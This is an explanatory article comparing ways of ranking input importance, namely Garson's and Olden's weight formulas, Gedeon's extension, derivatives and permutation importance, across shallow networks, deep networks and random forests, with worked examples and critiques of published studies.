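# Explaining deep neural networks and random forests with the protocols used for small shallow networks

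## Three kinds of model and what an explanation protocol returns

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units joined by weighted connections. A random forest is a large set of decision trees that vote on an answer or average their answers. Both are machine learning models, which a computer fits to cases with known answers and people then use to predict the answers for new cases. Either can predict well without showing users which inputs a prediction depends on, so people often call them "black boxes". Researchers have devised many procedures for measuring how much each input matters, but they designed several of the older ones for networks with one hidden layer and at most a few dozen units. Networks now often have many layers, and a forest has no units or connections, so not all of the older procedures work on these models.

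Ecologists began publishing work with neural networks in the mid-1990s. *Methodological Issues in Building, Training, and Testing Artificial Neural Networks* (Özesmi, Özesmi and Tan) lists models of fish abundance, golden eagle nest sites, phytoplankton and the damage that wild boar do to fields. Networks appealed to ecologists because they need no prior assumption about the shape of the relationship between, say, habitat and fish. But they are harder to interpret than a linear regression, which gives one signed coefficient per variable that ecologists can debate, because a network has several weights for every variable and no obvious way to combine them. *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (Olden, Joy and Death, 2004) traces the "black box" label in ecology to this lack of insight into the separate variables. In *Review and comparison of methods to study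 the contribution of variables*, Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek (2003) were already convinced that networks predicted well, and compared seven methods for explaining them.

Engineers had a more practical use for a ranking, which was to decide which inputs to leave out. A network will train on almost any set of inputs, and modellers tended to include everything they had. May, Dandy and Maier (2011), in *Review of Input Variable Selection Methods for Artificial Neural Networks*, complained that modellers did this with little thought for how it affected the model's complexity, training difficulty and performance. In medicine, the worry was about what a prediction was based on. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, considered it critical when analysing medical experiments to understand the interaction of variables that makes a model accurate. Clinicians were also used to regression, which gives the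 same coefficients every time it is fitted to the same data. But several networks with quite different weights can fit the same patients about equally well, according to the clinical tutorial *Opening the black box of neural networks* (2018).

A shortage of data kept these networks small. Özesmi and colleagues follow a rule of thumb of about ten training cases per weight, so a network with eight inputs and five hidden units, which has 45 connection weights, needs about 450 cases. On their own data, one hidden layer did as well as two, or better. Networks of this size are still in use. *Regulation of Tetraspanin CD63 in Chronic Myeloid Leukemia (CML)* (2025), for example, uses a protocol from 1991 to rank the activity of just five genes.

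### From inputs to output

A shallow network has one hidden layer. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by a connection weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function s. The output unit takes a weighted sum of the results:

output = w · s(Vx + b) + c

Here x is the list of inputs, V holds the weights from the inputs to the hidden units, w holds the weights from the hidden units to the output, and b and c are constants. Training starts from small random weights and adjusts them step by step to reduce the error on the known cases. Ecologists often chose the sigmoid for s, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and Park and Lek (2016), in *Artificial Neural Networks*, apply it at the output too. A ReLU unit uses a simpler function, relu(a) = max(0, a), which outputs the weighted sum a when it is positive and zero otherwise.

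A deep network has two or more hidden layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. With three hidden layers the formula becomes

output = w · s(V3 s(V2 s(V1x + b1) + b2) + b3) + c

Only the first set of weights, V1, applies directly to the inputs. A weight in V2 multiplies a hidden unit's output, which already combines all the inputs.

A random forest contains no weighted sums of the inputs. Biau and Scornet (2015), in *A Random Forest Guided Tour*, set out Breiman's procedure, which for a numerical answer runs as follows:

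1. Draw a random sample of the training cases and put them all in one cell.
2. Pick a few of the inputs at random, try every possible cut on each of them, and keep the cut that most reduces the variance of the answers within the cells.
3. Do the same in each new cell until the cells hold only a few cases. The result is one tree.
4. Repeat from the start, with a fresh sample each time, until there are M trees.
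5. For a new case x, find its cell in each tree, take the average answer of the sampled cases in that cell, and average over the trees:

output = (T1(x) + T2(x) + … + TM(x)) / M

If the answer is a class, such as ill or healthy, the cuts reduce the mixing of classes and the trees vote. The usual R package grows 500 trees by default. For numerical answers, it considers a third of the inputs at each cut and stops cutting a cell that has fewer than five cases. Each tree gives one value for each rectangular cell, so the forest's output is a surface of many small flat steps.

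### Size and depth

The older networks were easy to explain because they were small as well as shallow. Özesmi and colleagues recommend a diagram in which line thickness shows the size of each connection weight, but warn that nobody will gain any insight from it with 20 or more variables, which a network with one hidden layer can easily have. Lipton (2016) generalises the point in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person can work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time. By that test, a very deep decision tree or a linear model with a great many inputs may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

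People find some types of model easier to follow than others. In the user study *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), participants did better with decision trees than with neural networks or logistic regression (a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes), both at working out the model's answer and at working out how a changed input would alter it. Logistic regression had a clear advantage over neural networks only on the second task. The study used single trees, however, and a forest is much harder to follow. Tracing one input by hand through 500 trees, with ten splits on each path, would take 5,000 comparisons, and Breiman himself called a forest "impenetrable" to simple interpretation.

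For ReLU networks, we can separate size from depth more exactly by counting linear regions. Such a network divides its input space into regions, and its output is linear within each one. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each hidden unit switches on or off along a straight line, so 20 units create at most 211 regions. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, describe how a layer in a deep network can fold the input space so that several regions arrive at the next layer with the same values. The next layer's computation is then repeated in all of those regions, and the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers.

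Real networks seem to have far fewer regions than the maximum. In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved, under some conditions on the weights and constants, that the average number of regions in a network with random weights has an upper limit that depends on the number of units and inputs but not on the number of layers. They then trained networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, and counted regions on flat two-dimensional slices through the input space. For a network with N units, the count started near N²/2, which is 1,800 for 60 units, and changed little over 20 passes through the data. The conditions of the proof may not hold once training begins, so the evidence for trained networks comes from these experiments. If this finding is right, a network with 60 units in three layers usually has about as many regions as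 one with 60 units in a single layer.

Depth does make the pieces harder to trace back to the weights. In a shallow network, each hidden unit's boundary is straight, and the unit's own weights fix its position. In a deep network, a later unit's boundary can bend wherever it meets an earlier unit's boundary, so the later unit's weights alone no longer describe it. Some exact questions about a prediction are also computationally harder to answer for deeper networks than for shallow ones, as Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) proved in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*.

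### Scores, rankings and what they require

An explanation protocol is a fixed procedure that takes a trained model, and usually data, and returns an account of how the inputs affect its output. This account is usually a list of importance scores, one for each input. The ranking is the order of the inputs by score. Some protocols return other things, such as a set of rules or a curve that shows how the output changes as one input varies and the rest stay fixed.

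A ranking omits much that a user might want to know, including how far apart the inputs are in importance, whether an input raises or lowers the output, and whether it does so for all cases or a few. The ranking also depends on the protocol. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy, 2018) scored the inputs of the same tree-based model of house prices in Ames, Iowa, in two ways, by the splits in the trees and by how far the average prediction moved as each input varied. Both methods ranked the same three inputs highest, but neighbourhood and living area swapped places.

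Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation explains one prediction. *Toward Interpretable Machine Learning* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that predicts low strength for a batch of concrete. The batch's low cement content and below-average age pull the prediction down, and a large quantity of blast furnace slag partly offsets them. An engineer could use that to adjust the mix. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset, such as whether cement matters most for concrete in general. The rankings that ecologists wanted from their networks were mostly global. One way to get a global score is to average local ones, but an input that matters a great deal in a few unusual cases can then rank near the bottom.

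Protocols can be grouped by the part of the model they use. Garson's and Olden's methods combine the connection weights that lead from an input to the output. Derivative methods measure how steeply the output rises or falls with a tiny change in an input. Split-based scores add up the improvement from every split a forest makes on an input. The remaining protocols need only the model's predictions. The best known of these is permutation importance, which shuffles one input's values among the cases and records the rise in error.

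| The protocol uses | Shallow network | Deep network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection weights | Two sets to combine | A further set for each extra layer | None |
| Derivatives | Available | Available | Zero inside a cell, undefined at its edges |
| Splits | None | None | Available |
| Predictions only | Available | Available | Available |

People who compare models often use a different protocol for each. *Survival prediction models since liver transplantation* (2020) used Garson's method for its neural networks, and had to extend it because some of them had a second hidden layer. For the random forest, it used permutation importance and a measure that exists only for trees. If two such rankings differ, the difference might come from the models or from the protocols, and we can't tell which from the rankings alone.

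The classical stepwise method in Park and Lek's list is a borderline case under the definition. The analyst removes an input, retrains the network without it and notes the change in error. This measures how well a network can perform without the input, not how much the original network relied on it. The error may change little if another input carries the same information. Two improved versions in the same list come closer to measuring the original network's reliance on an input because they work on a network that is already trained. One deletes the input's connection weights, and the other holds the input at its mean value.

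### The example network

A very small shallow network is enough to make these differences concrete. The example network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden ReLU units:

f(x1, x2) = relu(3x1 + x2) − relu(3x1 − x2)

The sum in the first unit, 3x1 + x2, is never negative, so this unit always outputs the sum unchanged. The second unit outputs something other than zero only when 3x1 is greater than x2. That leaves two cases:

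- If 3x1 is at least x2, then f = (3x1 + x2) − (3x1 − x2) = 2·x2, and x1 cancels out.
- If 3x1 is less than x2, the second unit outputs zero and f = 3x1 + x2.

On the line 3x1 = x2 the two formulas give the same value, so the output changes slope there but doesn't jump. The second case covers a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1/3, 1). Its area is 1/2 × 1/3 × 1 = 1/6, so x1 affects the output in only one sixth of the input square.

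Local explanations at different points can therefore rank the two inputs in opposite orders. At (0.5, 0.5), the output is 1. Raising x2 by 0.1 increases it to 1.2, and raising x1 by 0.1 does not change it. At (0.1, 0.6), inside the triangle, the output is 0.9. Raising x2 by 0.1 increases it to 1.0, and raising x1 by 0.1 increases it to 1.2.

A global answer depends on the data as well as the formula. If the cases are spread evenly over the square, about one in six falls in the triangle. If x1 is never below 1/3 in the data, none does, and the network is 2·x2 for all those cases. A forest trained on the same function would have to approximate the triangle's slanting edge with rectangular steps, so it might well split on x1 where x1 has no effect. It would be hard to guess any of this from a glance at the network's weights, since both weights on x1 are 3 and those on x2 are only 1 and −1.

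## Reading importance from a network's connection weights

Training changes only a network's weights and constants, so the weights are a natural place to look for each input's importance. But each input has several weights, and it isn't obvious how to combine them. Garson published a formula for this in 1991, and Olden and colleagues argued for a rival one in 2004. Both formulas use only the weights and ignore the data and the constants, an omission that matters a good deal.

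### Garson's shares

Garson assumed that an input with larger weights sends a stronger signal through the network. His method divides up each hidden unit among the inputs, in proportion to the size of their weights. For a shallow network with one output, the steps are:

1. At each hidden unit, take the absolute value of every input's weight and divide it by the sum of those absolute values. This gives each input a share of the unit.
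2. Multiply the shares by the absolute value of the unit's output weight.
3. For each input, add up the results over all the hidden units.
4. Divide by the total for all inputs, so that the scores add up to 100%.

If V_hi is the weight from input i to hidden unit h, and w_h is the weight from that unit to the output, the score before the last step is

G_i = Σ_h |w_h| · |V_hi| / Σ_k |V_hk|

In the example network, the weights into the first hidden unit are 3 and 1, and those into the second are 3 and −1. At both units, x1 has a share of 3/4 and x2 has 1/4. Both output weights have an absolute value of 1, so the shares add up to 1.5 for x1 and 0.5 for x2, which gives scores of 75% and 25%. However, x1 affects the output in only one sixth of the input square. Elsewhere, its contribution through the second unit exactly cancels its contribution through the first. The formula misses this cancellation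 because it discards signs.

A second version of the formula is also in circulation. It puts the output weight inside the share:

|V_hi · w_h| / Σ_k |V_hk · w_h|

The output weight w_h multiplies every term in the numerator and denominator, so it cancels, and a hidden unit with almost no influence on the output counts as much as one that dominates it. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization*, attribute this version to Garson and treat the version that keeps the output weight as a later modification. But Luo, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment*, call the version with the output weight the Garson equation. "Garson's algorithm" in a paper could therefore refer to either version.

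Whether the output weights cancel can change which input ranks first. Ding and colleagues trained a network with six hidden units on 75 measurements of how fast a pair of enzymes removed the colour from a dye. The inputs were the enzyme ratio, the dye concentration and the product concentration. When the output weights cancel, dye concentration ranks first with 52% and the enzyme ratio last with 21%, but the enzyme ratio ranks first with 55% when the output weights are kept.

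The published weights show why. One hidden unit has an output weight of 12.85, and none of the other five exceeds 0.7 in size, so this unit accounts for about 90% of the total output weight. The enzyme ratio accounts for 60% of that unit's input weight. Dye concentration accounts for more than 75% in three of the other units, but those units have little effect on the importance scores unless the formula counts all six units equally.

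Keeping the output weight is clearly better, but two ReLU networks that compute the same function can still get different importance rankings. In relu(x1) + relu(x2), the two inputs play identical roles, and Garson's formula gives each 50%. Rewriting the first term as 0.1 · relu(10·x1) doesn't change the output for any input. The share of x1 in its unit is still 100%, but the unit's output weight drops from 1 to 0.1, so x1 falls to 9% and x2 rises to 91%.

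### Olden's signed sum

Olden's method keeps the signs. It multiplies the two weights on each path from an input to the output, and adds up the products:

O_i = Σ_h w_h · V_hi

For the example network, x1 scores 3·1 + 3·(−1) = 0, and x2 scores 1·1 + (−1)·(−1) = 2. A negative score would mean the input lowers the output. The rewriting trick does not change these scores, because the 10 and the 0.1 lie on the same path and multiply to 1.

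The scores 0 and 2 are also the exact slopes of the example network over five sixths of the square, where f = 2·x2. They are wrong in the remaining triangle, where the slope on x1 is 3. They summarize the whole square much better than Garson's 75% and 25%, though a user might conclude from the score of 0 that x1 can be left out.

Olden and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data, so they knew the true importance of the variables and could measure how closely each method's ranking matched it. Gevrey and colleagues had used a real ecological dataset, where the true importance was unknown. The signed sum had an average similarity of 0.92, against 0.28 to 0.74 for the other methods, and was the only one that consistently ranked all the variables correctly. Garson's algorithm came last, although ecologists used it more than any other method.

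How widely this result applies depends on the relationships they simulated. They describe these in the abstract only as "defined" numeric relationships, so it is unclear whether they were linear. Linear relationships would favour a signed sum, because a network can fit a straight line with its sigmoid units in the nearly straight middle part of their curves, and the signed sum for each input is then roughly proportional to that input's slope.

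A relationship that falls and then rises is much harder for Olden's method to detect. The network relu(x1 − 0.5) + relu(0.5 − x1) computes the distance between x1 and 0.5. Its output depends only on x1, but the weight products are 1 and −1, so Olden's score for x1 is 0. If the network had a second input with weights of zero, the signed sum would rank the two inputs equal, while Garson's formula would correctly give x1 100%. Olden and colleagues thought their results would generalise to other data, which seems reasonable for effects that mostly go in one direction, but not for one like this.

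The true importance was a property of the simulated data, so a method could describe the network accurately and still do badly because the network had fitted the data poorly. But poor fit would have affected all the methods, so it can't easily explain a gap as large as the one between 0.92 and 0.74.

### Units that never fire

Suppose we add a third hidden unit to the example network, with input weights of 5 and 0, a constant of −10 and an output weight of 5. The new term is

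5 · relu(5·x1 − 10)

Since x1 is never more than 1, the weighted sum is never more than −5, and the unit always outputs zero. The network therefore computes the same function as before. But Olden's score for x1 rises from 0 to 25, while its score for x2 stays at 2. Garson's score for x1 rises from 75% to 93%. Neither formula includes the constant of −10 that keeps the unit's output at zero.

This can happen in practice when a ReLU unit outputs zero for every training case. Small changes to its weights then make no difference to the error, so training doesn't correct them. A sigmoid unit is never completely off, but at either end of its curve its output barely changes with its input.

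The dye network seems to contain such a unit. Ding and colleagues scaled the inputs between −1 and 1, and the hidden unit with the large output weight has a constant of 5.02. Its weighted sum is therefore 5.02 when all three inputs are in the middle of their ranges. If it is a sigmoid unit, its slope there is less than 3% of the maximum, and its output changes noticeably only when the inputs are near the bottom of their ranges.

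Olden's scores for this network are 28.01 for the enzyme ratio, 10.16 for dye concentration and −3.64 for product concentration. When Ding and colleagues varied the network's inputs, the predicted rate fell as dye concentration rose, although the positive score suggests that more dye speeds up the reaction. The large, mostly flat unit contributes 17.22 to the dye's score. The other five units together contribute −7.06, so without the large unit the score would have been negative, in agreement with the network's behaviour.

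Song and Li (2019), in *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks*, doubted that weight-based measures would work well in deep networks because a unit's outgoing weights do not reflect its importance when the unit is inactive. The dye network shows that this problem can occur with only one hidden layer. More layers make it worse because a signal has to pass through several units in a row.

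### More hidden layers

Extending the signed sum to a deep network is easy on paper. A path from an input to the output now passes through one unit in each hidden layer. We multiply all the weights along it and add up the products for all the paths, which is the same as multiplying the weight matrices. For three hidden layers, the scores are the entries of

O = w · V3 · V2 · V1

*Variable importance using connection weights*, a documentation page for the R package NeuralNetTools, lists this as an advantage over Garson's algorithm. The package's version of Garson's algorithm accepts only one hidden layer and one output, according to *Variable importance using Garson's algorithm*.

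To see what the product measures, imagine that every unit simply passed on its weighted sum, so that s(a) = a. The formula for the network would collapse to

output = w · V3 · V2 · V1 · x + constant

If every unit in the network were linear, raising input i by 1 would change the output by the i-th entry of O, so the signed product would be the derivative of the output with respect to the inputs.

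The real network has a different derivative, because each unit responds with its own slope. Let D1, D2 and D3 be diagonal matrices that hold the slopes of the units in each layer for a particular case. By the chain rule, the derivative is

w · D3 · V3 · D2 · V2 · D1 · V1

In a ReLU network, a unit's slope is 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, so a unit that is off removes every path through it. Olden's score sets all these slopes to 1, as if every unit were on for every case.

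The error this causes tends to grow with depth. As a rough calculation, suppose each unit is on for half of the cases, independently of the others. A path through one hidden layer is then open half the time, and a path through four is open only one sixteenth of the time, but the score counts both in full. If all paths in a network were open equally often, counting them in full would only rescale the scores, without changing the ranking. But some units are on nearly always and others almost never, and we can't tell which from the weights alone.

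Cancellation makes the score even more fragile. In the example network, x1 has one path with a product of 3 and another with a product of −3, so its slope is 0 when both units are on and 3 when the second unit is off. A deep network can have tens of thousands of paths from each input, with positive and negative products. Their sum may be small even when the individual products are large, and switching off a few units could change its size or sign. This is a reason to calculate the derivative for actual cases rather than assume all the units are on.

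The alternative is to extend Garson's method, which avoids cancellation by ignoring signs. Gedeon (1996), in *Indicators of input contributions*, analysed the weight matrix of a trained network with a practical aim, which was to avoid training on irrelevant inputs. Kumar and Ravi (2022), in *Explainable Deep Belief Network based Auto encoder using novel Extended Garson Algorithm*, describe Gedeon's approach as covering inputs connected to two hidden layers, and report that it was slow for large networks. Their own extended Garson algorithm works for any number of layers:

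1. Replace every weight by its absolute value, and divide it by the total of the absolute weights entering the same unit. Do this for each layer, including the output layer.
2. Multiply the resulting matrices of shares together, from the inputs to the outputs.
3. Add up each input's row in the product, and rescale the totals so that they add up to 100%.

The later layers have limited influence on this score. The shares entering any unit add up to 1, so an input's final score is always a weighted average of its shares at the units in the first hidden layer. The later weights only determine how much each of those units counts in the average. If the first layer of a deep network consisted of the example network's two hidden units, x1 would have a share of 75% at both, and would score 75% whatever the later weights were. It would still score 75% if later layers subtracted one unit from the other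 so that x1 had no effect over most of the square.

Kumar and Ravi found that extra layers made little difference. On credit card fraud data, the top input scored 20.11% with two hidden layers and 20.09% with four. They thought the networks had become saturated with training. The averaging may also partly explain this. On a bank customer dataset, however, the combined share of the top eight inputs rose from 85% to 99%.

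Their experiments are a weak test of the method in a predictive network. Kumar and Ravi applied it to an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own inputs, so the scores measure what an input contributes to that reconstruction. An input can be important for this and useless for predicting whether a customer will default. They then trained ordinary predictive models on the top-scoring inputs and compared these with models trained on inputs chosen by a standard statistical test, the Wald chi-square. By their count, their method chose better inputs on two of four classification datasets and two of five regression datasets. On the loan default data, logistic regression scored 0.54 with their inputs and 0.71 with the inputs from the statistical test, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

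### One and two hidden layers on the same patients

*Survival prediction models since liver transplantation* shows more directly how a second hidden layer affects a Garson ranking. The data cover 62,294 people who received a liver transplant in the United States between 2005 and 2015. The researchers kept 97 predictors from more than 600 variables, 52 about the donor and 45 about the recipient. They trained the models on two thirds of the patients to predict the time until the transplanted liver failed or the patient died, and tested them on the other third.

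The shallow network had one hidden layer of 85 units, and the deep network had two hidden layers of 110 units each. The researchers gave both networks a separate input for each level of a categorical variable and ten more for the years since the transplant, for 129 inputs in all. The shallow network had 11,136 weights (including constants), and the deep one had 26,621. The researchers also grew a random survival forest, which predicts the time until an event, with 300 trees. The three models predicted about equally well, with an average error on the study's main measure of 0.180 for both networks and 0.182 for the forest.

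The researchers then reran the same models. The importance scores were stable with one hidden layer but "quite unstable" with two. They thought the instability might be due to overfitting with so many weights. We would also expect it from a protocol that uses only the weights, since networks with quite different weights can fit the same patients about equally well.

The published rankings of some of the main predictors were as follows:

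| Predictor | Network, one hidden layer | Network, two hidden layers | Survival forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous transplant | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Life support | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Hepatitis C status | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Diabetes | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Donor age | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Donor died of circulatory failure | 4 | Not in top 12 | Not in top 12 |

Donor age comes eighth, fourth and first, but these ranks exaggerate the differences between the networks. Donor age scored 0.020 in the shallow network, where life support came second with 0.025, and 0.023 in the deep network. The deep network's scores were so unstable that a rerun could easily move an input four places. The agreement on previous transplants is more convincing, because that input led the shallow network's list by a wide margin, with 0.035. An equal division among the 129 inputs would have given each about 0.008.

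The forest's result is harder to compare because its permutation importance scores apply to whole variables, while the networks' scores apply to single levels, such as one category of race. Donor age may have ranked first in the forest partly because it is a continuous variable. The researchers noted that forests tend to favour such variables.

Even a stable ranking can be inaccurate. The extra unit in the example network would give x1 the same inflated score every time we ran the calculation. The rerun does show that a single ranking from the deeper network was not a safe basis for choosing risk factors, even though that network predicted as well as the shallow one.

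### A deep network for loan default

*Disentangling Liquidity-Constrained from Strategic Default* (Bandyopadhyay, 2026) uses a ranking of this kind as the basis for an economic argument about why owners of commercial property stop paying their mortgages. Some have too little income from the property, while others could pay but choose not to because the property is now worth less than the debt. The study uses monthly records for 91,767 American commercial mortgages, with 33 variables, to compare the importance of a property's net operating income with that of the loan-to-value ratio, which is the size of the loan relative to the property's value. Most earlier research on commercial mortgages had treated loan-to-value as the main cause of default.

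Bandyopadhyay trained seven models, including a random forest and a deep network with hidden layers of 30, 20, 10 and 7 units. Income ranked above loan-to-value only in the deep network, whose importance scores came from Gedeon's method. Bandyopadhyay takes this ranking as a sign that the deep network captures interactions the other models miss, and describes Gedeon's scores as "comparable across all seven models".

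The importance scores can't be compared across all seven models because the study does not use Gedeon's method for all of them. The forest's scores come from permutation importance. Those for gradient boosting, which grows trees one after another to correct the remaining errors, come from adding up contributions across the trees. When income ranks higher in the network than in the forest, the difference could come from either the model or the protocol. The models' accuracy doesn't settle which ranking to believe, since on later data the forest and the network each misclassified 7% of the loans that were more than 120 days late. NeuralNetTools warns against comparing Olden's scores even between networks. Gedeon's scores share a common scale, but they still don't measure the rise in error that permutation importance does.

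Input scaling is a further problem. Bandyopadhyay scaled each variable to the range from 0 to 1 using its smallest and largest values. The largest net operating income was $1.09 billion, but half of the records fell between $268,000 and $1.1 million, so the middle half of the data covers less than a thousandth of the scaled range. For loan-to-value, the middle half covers about 9%. If the two inputs had equal weights, a typical difference in income would change the first layer's sums about 1/120 as much as a typical difference in loan-to-value. An importance score based only on the weights would still be the same for both inputs.

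The detailed results are also less clear than the headline about whether income matters more than leverage, because leverage may be split between two inputs. In a network trained on data from January 2017 to February 2020, income scored 0.72 and loan-to-value 0.67, relative to a top score of 1, ranking 18th and 23rd of the 24 inputs listed. A second loan-to-value ratio, calculated for the mortgage security, scored 0.90 and ranked far above both. When the training data stopped in November 2019, this second ratio scored 0.55 and income 0.51.

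For some outcomes the order reverses. Bandyopadhyay trained separate networks to recognise loans in particular states, and loan-to-value scored higher than income for repossessed properties. The study's explanation, that the owner's income no longer matters by then, is plausible. But the order also reversed for loans 90 to 120 days late, the study's threshold for default, where loan-to-value scored 0.71 and income 0.62. That network missed 91% of the loans it was meant to find, so its weights are weak evidence either way.

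The main ranking, with income above loan-to-value, held when Bandyopadhyay removed other variables one at a time and retrained the network, and again when the training data ended before the 2008 financial crisis. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on one choice of variables or one period. But every check used the same protocol with the same scaling, so none could reveal a bias in the protocol. Permutation importance for the deep network would have been a better test, because the study already had those scores for the forest.

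### Why a forest has no weights to read

Gedeon's method cannbe applied to the forest, because the trees contain no weighted sums. The only numbers in a tree are the thresholds at which it splits the inputs and the answers stored in its cells.

A tree's thresholds show where its output changes, not by how much. If a tree splits x1 at 0.9 and x2 at 0.1, that doesn't mean x1 has the stronger effect. The values stored in the leaves do show how much the output changes, but splits on several inputs may define a single leaf, so its value can't be credited to one input.

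We could write a tree as a network by turning each cut into a unit. A cut at x1 = 0.9, for example, would become a unit that outputs 1 when x1 − 0.9 is positive and 0 otherwise. Every cut on every input would then have a connection weight of 1, and the thresholds would become the units' constants. Garson's and Olden's formulas don't use constants, so they would discard the thresholds that distinguish one cut from another. Scores designed for forests start instead from the improvement each cut made during training.

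## Measuring importance by derivatives

Olden's score is the slope that a network's output would have if every unit were on. The partial derivatives protocol uses the actual slope at every case in the data. Researchers have applied it to small networks since the mid-1990s. Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020), in *NeuralSens*, describe a version for the statistics language R:

1. At each case x, calculate the slope of the output with respect to each input, s_i(x) = ∂f/∂x_i, while the other inputs stay fixed.
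2. Average each input's slopes over all the cases. The sign of the mean shows whether the input tends to raise or lower the output.
3. Calculate the standard deviation of the slopes, which measures how much the input's effect varies between cases.
4. Average the squared slopes and rank the inputs by the result. (The R package then takes the square root, which leaves the ranking unchanged.)

The example network has only two sets of slopes, one for the triangle and one for the rest of the square. With inputs uniform on the unit square, the mean squared slope of x1 is 5/6 × 0² + 1/6 × 3² = 1.5, and that of x2 is 5/6 × 2² + 1/6 × 1² = 3.5.

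| Input | Slope outside the triangle | Slope inside it | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.5 |
| x2 | 2 | 1 | 1.83 | 0.37 | 3.5 |

So x2 ranks first, as it did with Olden's formula, but x1 no longer scores zero. The extra hidden unit never fires, so its slope is zero for every case and it can't inflate the score of x1 as it did with both weight formulas.

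The mean and standard deviation of the slopes give a rough idea of the shape of an effect. Pizarroso and colleagues simulated data in which the output was x1² − 0.5·x2 plus a little noise, and a third input, x3, had no effect. In their trained network, the slopes for x1 averaged about 0 with a standard deviation of about 2. The slopes for x2 stayed close to −0.5, as expected for a straight line, and those for x3 stayed close to 0. Judged by the mean alone, x1 would seem unimportant because its effect falls and then rises, but the mean square of its slopes is well above 0.

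They also trained 50 networks from different starting weights at each of three sizes, and found that the scores barely varied once a network had enough hidden units to predict well. They conclude that accurate networks will have the same slopes whatever their structure. That seems too strong, because adding 0.001·sin(1000·x1) to a network's output changes each prediction by at most 0.001 but changes the slope with respect to x1 by up to 1. A network with a few smooth units is unlikely to learn such a ripple, but a deep network has more capacity to do so.

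Slopes also depend on units. If we measure an input in metres instead of kilometres, its slope falls by a factor of 1,000, so the inputs need a common scale before we rank them by slope.

Even on a common scale, an input that matters a great deal in one region can rank low. Pizarroso, Alfaya and colleagues (2023), in *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks*, propose replacing the single score with a curve:

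M_α = (mean of |s_i|^α)^(1/α)

At α = 1 the measure is the average size of the slope, at α = 2 it is the root mean square, and as α grows it approaches the largest slope in the data. In the example network, x2 ranks higher at α = 2, with a value of 1.87 against 1.22 for x1. The curves cross at α = 4, after which x1 ranks higher, approaching 3 while x2 approaches 2. The two rankings differ only in how much weight they give to a steep effect in a small region, so neither is wrong.

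### Any number of layers

The calculation extends to deep networks without new assumptions. Each extra hidden layer adds a matrix of weights and a matrix of unit slopes to the chain-rule product in the previous section. Software for training networks already multiplies such matrices from the output backwards, and one pass gives the output's slope with respect to every input for a given case.

The calculation is therefore not difficult for a deep network. But a slope describes only a tiny neighbourhood of a case, and that neighbourhood may be unrepresentative.

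### Shattered gradients

The gradient is the list of a function's slopes with respect to each of its inputs. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how the gradient varies from one input value to the next. They built untrained ReLU networks with one input and 200 units per hidden layer, and calculated the slope at 256 evenly spaced points between −2 and 2, less than 0.02 apart. With one hidden layer, neighbouring points had similar slopes, because each change in slope comes from only one unit switching on or off. With 24 layers, the slopes looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the one before.

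Their explanation comes from counting paths. Suppose each of two cases turns on half the units in every layer, and a quarter of the units are on for both. Over L layers, a fraction 1/2^L of the paths is open for each case, but only 1/4^L is open for both. The weights are random and independent, so only the shared paths make the two slopes similar. Their correlation is therefore

(1/4^L) / (1/2^L) = 1/2^L

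This is about 0.001 for ten layers. Two almost identical inputs would share more units than this assumes, so their slopes would be more alike.

Many deep networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The signal can then bypass each layer even when the layer's units are inactive, so the correlation falls more slowly, as (3/4)^L, which is about 0.06 for ten layers. It falls more slowly still if the network also multiplies each layer's contribution by a factor β and uses batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's signals across a batch of cases. The correlation is then roughly proportional to 1/(β√L). For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.7 when β is 0.1 and 0.1 when β is 1.

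All of this applies to networks before training, and they expected training to reduce the problem. But in *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found sharp fluctuations in the slopes of a trained image classifier. As they gradually altered an image by an amount too small for a person to see, the slopes for one pixel changed greatly, although the network classified every version correctly. One pixel in one image is weak evidence about trained networks in general, but it shows that training doesn't always remove the fluctuations.

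Shattering affects the three summaries differently. Slopes of opposite sign cancel in the mean, so an input with an erratic effect can look unimportant. Slopes don't cancel in the mean square, but it includes fluctuations too small to matter. The sine ripple described above would add about 0.5 to the mean squared slope of x1, a third of that input's score in the example network, but would barely change the predictions.

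### Saturation

An input can also have no slope at a case where it matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-unit example:

f(x) = 1 − relu(1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x rises from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. This is saturation, which *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) defines as the flattening of a model's output around the input.

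The example network saturates too. At (1, 1) the output is 2 and the slope with respect to x1 is zero, but lowering x1 to 0 would halve the output. Depth makes saturation more likely in sigmoid networks. A sigmoid unit's slope is never more than 1/4, so four layers multiply the gradient by at most 1/256, before counting the weights.

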